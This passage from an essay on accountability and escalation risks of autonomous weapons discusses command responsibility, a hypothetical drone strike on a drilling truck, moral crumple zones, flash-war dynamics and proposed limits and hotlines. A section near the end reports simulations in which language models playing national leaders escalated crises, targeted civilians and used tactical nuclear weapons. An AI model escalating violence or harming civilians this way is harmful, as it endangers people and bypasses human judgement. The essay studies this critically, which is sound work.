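Under the law of armed conflict, a state is liable for violations by its armed forces, whether or not any individual is held responsible. The victims' side does not have to find out which officer or engineer made the mistake. But if soldiers kill civilians through an honest mistake after taking every feasible precaution, they may not have broken the law, and the state may owe nothing. Even when the state does pay, its liability sends nobody to prison, so it meets only part of the demand in the first premise.

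### What a commander must have known and failed to do

Under international criminal law, commanders can be convicted of crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets the conditions. According to Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, forces under the commander's effective control must have committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to. The commander must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime or have it punished.

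For example, a colonel hears that one of her platoons has shot prisoners. She does nothing, and a week later the platoon shoots more. She is guilty even if she hated what they did. If she had stopped reading reports to avoid finding out, she would probably still be guilty, because she should have known.

Command responsibility is a poor fit for an unforeseen software error. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* explains that the doctrine assumes a relationship between two people. A colonel controls her platoon through orders, training and the threat of punishment, and none of these works on a drone in the same way. The doctrine also requires that a subordinate whom a court could punish committed the underlying crime in full, including the required state of mind.

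Article 30 of the statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, in which a person foresees that harm may occur and accepts the risk, and that the court confirmed this reading in the Katanga case. If an operator lets a drone attack a truck because he sincerely mistakes it for a rocket launcher, he has committed no war crime, because he did not intend to kill civilians. His commander then cannot be held responsible under the "should have known" standard, because there was no crime to prevent.

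Criminal responsibility depends partly on how likely the error was, because Article 30 also covers people who know that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. In the earlier model of a drone hunting tanks, a large search area and a long flight produced about ten wrongful attacks in a single mission. A commander who understood that figure would be close to knowing that civilians would die. A small area and a short flight produced one wrongful attack in fifty missions, and a commander who understood that would only be knowingly taking a risk. If nobody had discovered the error, the commander would not know about the risk.

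The doctrine still works when a person misuses the weapon. An operator who deliberately sends a drone to attack a village commits a crime, just as he would with a rifle, and his commander must try to prevent or punish it. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists other grounds for conviction, such as instigating or aiding a crime, but these also generally require a guilty state of mind. National military law can cover more cases, because many countries punish negligent killing or dereliction of duty.

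### A strike on a drilling truck

In a hypothetical case, an army sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers mounted on trucks. The drone shows its operator each target it selects, then attacks after eight seconds unless he stops it. It hits a truck carrying a folded drilling mast and kills four people who had come to dig wells.

The developer trained the software on 50,000 pictures, of which only 30 showed drilling trucks. She noted in the technical file that the software might confuse launchers with civilian trucks carrying long loads. She could perhaps have looked for more pictures, but she disclosed the limitation, so Sparrow's first reason for excusing programmers applies to her. If she had kept quiet to save the contract, she would deserve much of the blame.

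The tester showed the software 1,000 civilian vehicles. It mistook ten for launchers, an error rate of 1 per cent. But eight of those ten were among the 40 trucks with long loads, so the error rate for those trucks was 20 per cent. He reported this and asked for another month of tests. An official in the procurement office refused, and wrote "99 per cent accurate" in the one-page summary for commanders.

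The commander read the summary. She also had a week-old message saying that an aid organization was drilling wells in the valley, but saw no connection between the two. She could have called the organization or kept the drone away from the wells. She failed to take an easy precaution, though she had no way of knowing about the 20 per cent.

The operator saw a blurred infrared image labelled "launcher, 97 per cent". The previous 60 labels had been correct, and he let the countdown run. He could have stopped the attack, but nothing on the screen gave him a reason to.

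None of them intended to kill civilians, so the International Criminal Court probably could not convict anyone. A national court martial might punish the commander for ignoring the message. The state had the information it needed to avoid the attack and failed to use it, so it probably violated its duty to take precautions and owes compensation.

The official deserves most of the blame, because he knew about the 20 per cent, had the power to act on it and left it out of the summary. An inquiry that questioned only the developer, the tester, the commander and the operator might miss him. The case therefore shows a gap in criminal law, even though moral responsibility is fairly clear.

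The moral gap would be real if the facts were slightly different. If nobody had thought of drilling trucks, the tests had revealed no pattern and no message had arrived, everyone would have acted reasonably and four people would still be dead. The army would owe their families an explanation, but nobody might be to blame.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

The operator in the valley is the most exposed to blame because he was the last person who could have stopped the attack. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people in such positions can take the blame for systems they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

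One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the automation handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The display made it harder to see that he should have lowered it. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning, which resumed whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

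The French investigators cited the frozen sensors, the system's feedback and the training as causes, along with the crew's reactions. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish also criticizes how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under this standard only the pilot can be at fault when the handover goes wrong.

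In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber had disabled a braking function that might have helped. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. *Silicon Valley zieht in den Krieg* (Schwarz, 2020) reports that the driver had been watching a video, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

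These are civilian accidents, and Elish studied how the public assigns blame, not how courts do. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. By the time newspapers reported the accidents, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado also looked beyond the Patriot crew, to the system's software and the crew's training. A slow and thorough investigation seems to protect operators better than a quick one.

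A stop button can make an operator easier to blame while giving him very little control. The operator in the valley had only eight seconds, but afterwards anyone can say that he could have pressed the button. Filler uses the term "moral car wash" for the temptation senior leaders face to plead that they knew or controlled too little, which leaves the blame with the people below them.

### Handing conscience to the apparatus

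Even if an inquiry correctly identifies the person to blame, that person may never have felt responsible. The German philosopher Günther Anders feared this in 1956, when he wrote about using an "electronic brain" to make a morally difficult decision in the Korean War. He called such computers "electronic conscience automatons" and described a human standing beside the purring machine as it takes over the responsibility, washing his hands, half grateful and half triumphant.

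Anders thought people would welcome this because they felt ashamed when they compared themselves with their own products, which engineers can keep improving while people stay much the same. Schwarz builds on this idea in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*. A computer can weigh gains against losses only if both are finite numbers, so it must assign a finite number to a human life. The calculation leaves out anything that nobody can count, such as the fear in a village where drones circle every night.

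Schwarz, a political theorist in London, names three conditions for acting responsibly: freedom to choose, enough knowledge to judge the consequences, and time. Military AI mainly threatens the last two. She adds that moral judgement is a skill that people lose if they stop practising.

Schwarz applies this to the "ethical governor", a program proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. It checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and withholds permission if it finds a violation, though two operators together can override it. She objects that it would not detect that the system had misidentified a soldier who was laying down his weapon, or that someone had set the limit for civilian deaths too high. Operators who see "permission granted" have little reason to look further.

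In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons in a longer history of systematic killing. People carried out some of the worst killing in history coldly, by sorting their victims into categories and following procedures. The absence of rage and fear in machines, which supporters of these weapons often point out, therefore does not by itself prevent atrocities. The psychologist Herbert Kelman identified three things that weaken the usual restraints on violence: approval from someone in authority, routine that leaves few moments at which anyone has to decide, and a view of the victims as no longer human.

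Renic and Schwarz find all three in automated killing, even when a person remains in the process. The software's apparent superiority takes the place of the authority, the division of labour creates the routine, and the target becomes a statistical pattern. Their earlier example is the American drone programme, which began by targeting confirmed terrorists of the highest rank. The standards for choosing targets fell as the strikes became routine. President Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

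Suppose an army has solved every problem discussed so far. Its software is rarely wrong, a named officer approves each attack, and the records are complete. The officer approves 40 attacks a day, more than 10,000 in a working year, and refuses three. He could defend every decision, but he has learned to ask whether the score is above the threshold and has stopped asking whether this person has to die. When a new order lowers the threshold, or adds people who only cooked for the militants, he has almost no practice in saying no. He has become something close to Baudissin's "functionary of violence". The records will show exactly who approved the attacks, but keeping them does not restore the judgement that might have prevented those attacks.

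The historical evidence for this danger is suggestive but not conclusive. People took part in every step of the drone programme, so it shows that standards can fall without autonomous weapons, but not that AI makes the decline worse. Renic and Schwarz note that the dehumanization occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts describe drone pilots as close to their targets and under great strain. They also stress that they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. Neither they nor Anders measured whether officers who work with such software become worse at moral judgement.

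### Old dilemmas at a higher speed

Filler, who wrote for a Pentagon research and teaching centre in Hawaii but speaks only for himself, shares many of these worries. He fears that leaders will lose the habit of moral judgement and take a certified result as grounds for a clear conscience. But he denies that AI creates a new kind of moral problem. Artillery and bombers separated soldiers from their victims long ago, and the telegraph, the radio and the intercontinental missile each shortened the time for decisions. Rifles, like AI, have no intentions. He argues that if nobody answers for an attack, an institution has chosen that outcome, either deliberately or through negligence.

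One model for responsibility in automated warfare is the captain of an American warship. If her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship while she is asleep, she loses her command, because it was her job to build a crew that acts properly without her.

Filler also thinks that refusing to use AI can be wrong. Suppose a commander could probably spare civilians with an AI system that is more precise and tightly limited, but less proven. If she chooses a human process that is more predictable but slower or less discriminating, he argues, she accepts avoidable deaths to keep herself free of blame. *Robots and Respect* (2016), an earlier reply to Sparrow, similarly argues that autonomous weapons show no less respect for the enemy than the weapons armies already accept.

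The comparison with the captain is limited because she can question her watch officer, observe him on a difficult night and replace him. The commander in the valley could not question the software and relied on a summary that misled her. Losing a command is also a mild consequence compared with a conviction for killing someone. Filler would answer that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to use it. By that standard, the commander in the valley should never have launched the drone. Most officers given a one-page summary would also fall short, and an army in a hurry would be tempted to require only a half-day course instead.

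The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Renic and Schwarz also say that autonomous weapons speed up problems that existed before. Filler is right that nobody needs a new moral theory to judge the procurement official, but an old remedy can fail at a larger scale. He compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on an unverified report. As the example of the twenty reviewers showed, however, a headquarters may receive more reports than it can verify, even if its commander is conscientious.

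### What armies could do about it

An army can adopt most of the proposed remedies without waiting for a treaty.

| Remedy | Effect in the case of the drilling truck | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owners | The official has to sign for the 20 per cent error rate | The army names someone who has no power to refuse |
| Decision logs | Investigators can see the blurred image, the score and the eight seconds | The log records that the operator did nothing, but not what he understood |
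| Investigations | Someone compares the test results, the summary and the message about the wells | The ministry withholds files, or the inquiry stops at the operator |
| Compensation without proof of fault | The families receive money without having to show who made the mistake | The state pays and changes nothing |

Named owners are the most useful of these because they can prevent an attack as well as explain one. Filler argues that armies should deploy a system only when they can show who answers for it, including who accepted each risk and each shortcut. An official who must put his name beside "20 per cent" will probably think about it longer than one who writes "99 per cent accurate" anonymously. But the owner must be able to delay or refuse. A junior officer who signs because the colonel told him to would take the blame for a decision he didn't control.

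Logs are necessary and easy to keep, and AI systems can record more than a frightened person will remember. Filler warns, however, that being able to trace a decision is not the same as holding someone accountable for it. A log should show what the operator could see and for how long, because otherwise it may make a rushed reaction look like a free choice. Someone outside the unit must also be able to read it.

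Investigators face a conflict between learning from a mistaken attack and punishing those responsible. Civil aviation usually separates the safety inquiry from any criminal case, so that pilots can admit mistakes. A military version could keep an operator's statements to the safety inquiry out of his court martial, while prosecutors collected their own evidence. Victims' families may see this as protecting the guilty, but without that protection the operator may stay silent about the blurred image, and the next crew will get the same software. A second inquiry from outside also helps, as the British one did after the loss of the Tornado, but the well-diggers' families would have no allied defence ministry to conduct one for them.

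Compensation without proof of fault is the only remedy that works when everyone acted reasonably. Iran Air Flight 655 is a rough precedent. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. The settlement took almost eight years and a case before the International Court of Justice, which people from a remote valley could not file themselves. A standing fund could pay them within months if they had to show only that the army's weapon caused the deaths.

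But compensation alone gives a ministry the wrong incentive. Suppose it expects ten wrongful attacks with four deaths each and pays 100,000 dollars per death, or four million in total. If another month of testing costs six million and would prevent all ten attacks, a ministry that looked only at its budget would skip the tests and pay the families. It would then be treating lives as finite sums in a calculation, as Anders feared. A compensation scheme therefore needs a rule that each payment starts an investigation, and that the army stops using the software against similar targets until investigators find the cause.

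## Whether faster forces make escalation harder to stop

An inquiry into a mistaken attack takes months, but if the victims belong to a hostile state, its forces may retaliate within the hour and its automated weapons within seconds. The danger is escalation, a rise in violence that can turn a clash into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one.

### How a clash could grow before anyone decides

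In a hypothetical example, two navies, Blue and Red, patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. A Blue boat mistakes sunlight on the water for a missile launch and jams the nearest Red radar. Red's software treats jamming as the start of an attack, which it often is, and fires at the boat. Blue's software returns fire, and Red's responds in turn. Each program reacts as its designers intended, and neither government has decided to fight. Blue's engineers could test their program only against a guess about Red's, because neither navy would show its software to the other.

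For example, if two automated systems each respond to the other within 5 seconds and leaders need 10 minutes to confer, the systems can make 120 responses, 60 from each side, before a human decides.

The damage depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. If every response is 5 per cent stronger than the last, the violence reaches about 350 times its starting level after 120 responses (1.05 to the 120th power). If every response is 5 per cent weaker, it falls to about 0.2 per cent of that level. Commanders set the rules for responding in peacetime, so they can build a force that reacts quickly but lets a clash die down. But armies often want to hit back a little harder to deter the next attack, and if both sides follow that rule, the violence keeps growing.

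Weapons also take time to travel, and they run out. A missile that flies for two minutes allows only five responses in ten minutes. If two navies with 40 missiles each take turns firing one every 5 seconds, both will run out after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Escalation at machine speed is therefore most plausible where effects arrive almost at once, as with jamming, cyberattacks, or guns and drones already at close range. States that threaten each other with missiles from hundreds of kilometres away would usually have at least a few minutes before a missile arrived.

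### The flash crash of 2010

The American analyst Paul Scharre coined the term "flash war" for such a clash, Grünwald and Kehl report, by analogy with the "flash crash" on the American stock market. On May 6, 2010, an investment fund's program began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to a share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program sold faster when others traded more, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and repeatedly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

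The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania writes that investigators found the high-frequency programs were the main drivers of the crash. In their joint report, American regulators put more weight on the fund's large sale, whose effect these programs then amplified. Their account fits the example of the strait better, because an ordinary instruction set off a chain of reactions among programs that different owners had never tested together.

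The analogy between a trading halt and a pause in naval fighting fails in several ways. The exchange could stop everyone at once because they all traded through it, but nobody can do that to two hostile navies. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades afterwards, but deaths can't be reversed. When trading resumed, the companies were worth much the same as before, whereas after a five-second pause in fighting, the sunk boats would still be lost and the navies would still have a reason to distrust each other.

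Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs run all day, but most weapons sit unused for months, and a commander can require an order before they fire. Militaries therefore have more opportunity than markets to prevent a runaway exchange of fire, though much less opportunity to repair the damage.

### Why Sauer and Schörnig expect less stability

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer distinguish two dangers. In an arms race, one side's new weapons lead the other to deploy more, which leads the first to do the same. In a crisis, some weapons give leaders a reason to attack quickly, before they have collected reliable information.

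One Cold War example is the missile with several warheads. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so whoever fired first gained an advantage. This increased the pressure to "launch on warning", which meant firing in the 10 to 30 minutes between a warning and the arrival of the enemy's warheads. False alarms in early-warning systems therefore became much more dangerous. Fear of an accidental war helped persuade the superpowers to limit such missiles and missile defences.

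Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to produce a similar race for speed. A drone that needs no radio link can beat a remotely controlled one because it avoids the delay between an operator's command and the drone's response. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine follows the same reasoning, stating that rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

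Altmann and Sauer also describe a restraint on this race. Autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, so armies have a selfish reason to keep people involved. Sauer told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, that the leading countries know very well that the risks of escalation are considerable. Knowing this may not be enough to restrain them if each government fears falling behind. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* proposes a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

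The political scientist Niklas Schörnig is more concerned with how speed affects the people who remain in charge. In an essay in the collection by Rogg and colleagues, he cites the German army's development office, which expects the time for some decisions to fall from hours to minutes or even seconds. By his simple calculation, if the amount of information doubles while the time for a decision halves, the workload quadruples. He acknowledges that the real relationship may be less neat and that good software can take over part of the work.

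Schörnig thinks politicians will cope worse than officers, because most of them do not deal with military questions every day. A minister who has little time and fears the worst may accept or demand a higher state of alert. In Germany, parliament must normally approve armed missions abroad, and it cannot debate in seconds. An emergency exception would keep the procedure legal but leave the decision to whoever was on duty.

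His argument about miscalculation starts from a theory in which states fight mainly because they misjudge each other's strength. If both knew who would win, they could agree on a settlement and avoid the losses. Suppose two states each have 100 drones. Each can count the other's drones but cannot see that an update has doubled how often they hit their targets. Both may then expect to win. Uncertainty can also make a government more cautious, so this argument is weaker than the one about time. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the American journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, makes the related point that AI's effect on stability depends as much on what a state believes AI can do as on what it can do.

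Schörnig sees arms control partly as a way to slow things down. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe prevented armies from massing troops for a surprise attack, and the Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory at 72 hours' notice. Faster transport and invisible software improvements undermine such rules. Political decisions have since damaged these treaties more than technology has. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in 2023.

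### When faster machines give leaders more time

Faster collection of information can also slow down the decision to fight. Grünwald and Kehl say autonomous systems could make a crisis more stable in this way, because leaders who get better information earlier have longer to consider the consequences. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on October 14, 1962. President Kennedy learned of them on October 16 and did not announce his response until October 22. Several advisers wanted air strikes at first, but because the photographs came early, they had six days to discuss a blockade instead.

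Faster software can give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and staff need 8 minutes to confirm the warning, leaders have 7 minutes left. Software that cuts confirmation to 2 minutes would leave them 13. They keep the extra 6 minutes only if the enemy does not deploy a faster missile and their own generals do not use the time to launch sooner. The benefit also depends on the warning being correct.

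Missile defence can also calm a conflict. If a gun shoots down a rocket before it lands, a government has no dead soldiers to avenge and can wait before responding. Between nuclear powers, the effect may be the opposite. A state with good defences could attack first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left, which is why missile defence worried strategists in the Cold War.

Uncrewed weapons may also make losses easier to accept. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because about 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Grünwald and Kehl describe the opposite risk, that states will send uncrewed aircraft on more provocative missions and shoot them down more readily. In 2019 the absence of a crew may have made it easier both for Iran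 to fire and for Trump to hold back, but he could hold back only because no automated system had already retaliated.

### What wargames and simulations have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from the American research organization RAND, drew on the best-known wargame about autonomous forces. The game was set in the Pacific, with players representing the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their weapons to more autonomous settings to show resolve. This is worrying because leaders might remove the human check on escalation in a crisis, when they need it most.

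A single game can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. In such games, people usually decide what the imagined machines would do, so the result partly reflects what they already believe. RAND also did not publish a comparison with the same crisis at a slower speed, so it is hard to say how much speed contributed to the result. Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios.

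They also suggested learning from real accidents in which autonomous systems had attacked friendly or civilian targets, according to DefenceTalk. One of the Patriot incidents of 2003 resembles the start of a flash war. An American jet fired on a Patriot radar because the jet's equipment had warned the pilot that a radar had locked on to him. The exchange went no further, probably because both sides belonged to the same coalition and could find out what had happened.

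Researchers have also let language models, the software behind chatbots, play the leaders in a crisis. *Digital Escalation Potential*, an essay on military ethics, reports early experiments in which the models regularly chose nuclear weapons and gave poor reasons for doing so. This overstates the findings of the best-known study from 2024, by Rivera and colleagues, in which the models entered arms races and escalated conflicts but rarely launched nuclear attacks. The models tested are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

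Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored each attack by the civilian deaths expected from it, and the average score rose 68 per cent, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

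This rise could mean that the models become less careful as a crisis continues, or that the crises got worse and human commanders would have accepted more harm too. Only a comparison with people could show the latter. Drinkall studied the choice of targets more than escalation itself, and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The large gap between LLaMA and Gemini is the more useful result, because an army may get very different advice depending on which it buys.

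In *AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 study of nuclear escalation, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated crises against one another. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in to its opponent. The behaviour seen in 2024 has therefore not disappeared in newer models.

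These simulations do not predict what a government would do. A model faces no consequences when a simulated city is destroyed, and it was trained partly on stories and histories in which crises tend to go wrong. Real leaders fear for their own lives and have to persuade allies, generals and voters, any of whom may refuse. But leaders have also started wars that a cautious program might have avoided. The simulations are most relevant to governments that plan to use such models to draft their options.

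The simulations also provide little evidence about the effects of machine speed. In Drinkall's simulations each turn represents a day, so the models had as much simulated time as a human cabinet. A better test would run the same crisis with responses after five seconds, five minutes and five hours, and have people and models play the same roles.

### Keeping nuclear decisions with people

The proposal with the most support is that a human should always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. China endorsed the principle in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of December 2026, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made a comparable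 pledge.

The clearest case for the pledge is an incident from September 1983, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2019) includes in its study of AI and nuclear risk. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. A machine that launched on warning would have started a nuclear war, and a more obedient officer might have done the same.

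Automation bias could make human control a formality if leaders have only six minutes to decide. The 2022 pledge partly addresses this problem because it also covers the information behind the decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Neither prevents conventional weapons from threatening nuclear forces. Grünwald and Kehl describe autonomous weapons that might find missile silos or submarines, wait nearby and attack them together on command. A government that feared such an attack might launch early, even if humans made the whole decision. Submarines that an enemy cannot find may therefore give leaders more time than any promise about AI.

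### Limits, hotlines and delays

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes battlefield "circuit breakers" modelled on those in stock markets. When fighting passed a set intensity, AI systems would automatically lose some autonomy, giving commanders time to assess the situation. In the strait, a limit of three automatic responses on each side would stop the exchange after 30 seconds. It would stop even if only Blue had the limit, provided Red's software only responded to attacks.

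An enemy who knew the limit could provoke three responses and then attack while Blue's boats held their fire. A better rule would distinguish between stopping an incoming weapon and striking back. Blue's boats could shoot down any number of missiles, because this gives Red's software little to respond to, but they would need a person's permission to attack the launcher. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defensive systems can already fire automatically at the source of an attack. The rule should apply to those systems first.

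A state can decide by itself to limit how many times a weapon may strike back. The American directive limits an attack's time and area but does not set this limit, and no government appears to have publicly accepted one.

Several rival states have hotlines, but these help only if people use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was in Pakistani airspace for a little under four minutes and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India did not acknowledge the accident until two days later, although the two armies have a hotline. Automated forces exchanging a response every 5 seconds could have made more than 40 responses while the missile was in Pakistani airspace. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

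*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. It is modeled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters between US and Soviet ships and aircraft at sea. Sharing this information in advance could help a rival recognize a malfunction if one happens in a crisis. No states appear to have signed such an agreement for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, however, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents, though it is unclear whether the channel will cover weapons.

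Sixty countries have endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, according to the same article. The declaration sets out norms of behaviour but does not create a hotline. An early American draft included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

A hotline is also too slow for the first minutes of a clash. If officers need three minutes to reach each other, the machines in the strait will already have made 36 responses. A call can end the fighting only if something else has already made the machines pause, so a hotline works much better with an automatic limit.

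An agreed delay would give both sides that pause. Blue and Red could promise to wait 15 minutes before striking back after losing an uncrewed boat. Their leaders need 10 minutes to confer, so people would make the first decision to retaliate. Each side would give up little by waiting when no lives were at stake, and would quickly notice if the other broke the promise. The promise would be much harder to keep after the loss of a crewed ship, or if waiting meant losing the weapons needed to strike back.

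No government appears to have accepted such a delay for automated weapons. The UN talks on autonomous weapons deal mainly with the law of armed conflict, so rivals would probably have to negotiate delays directly with each other. They could begin with uncrewed patrols in one disputed area, where each could see within weeks whether the other was observing the delay.
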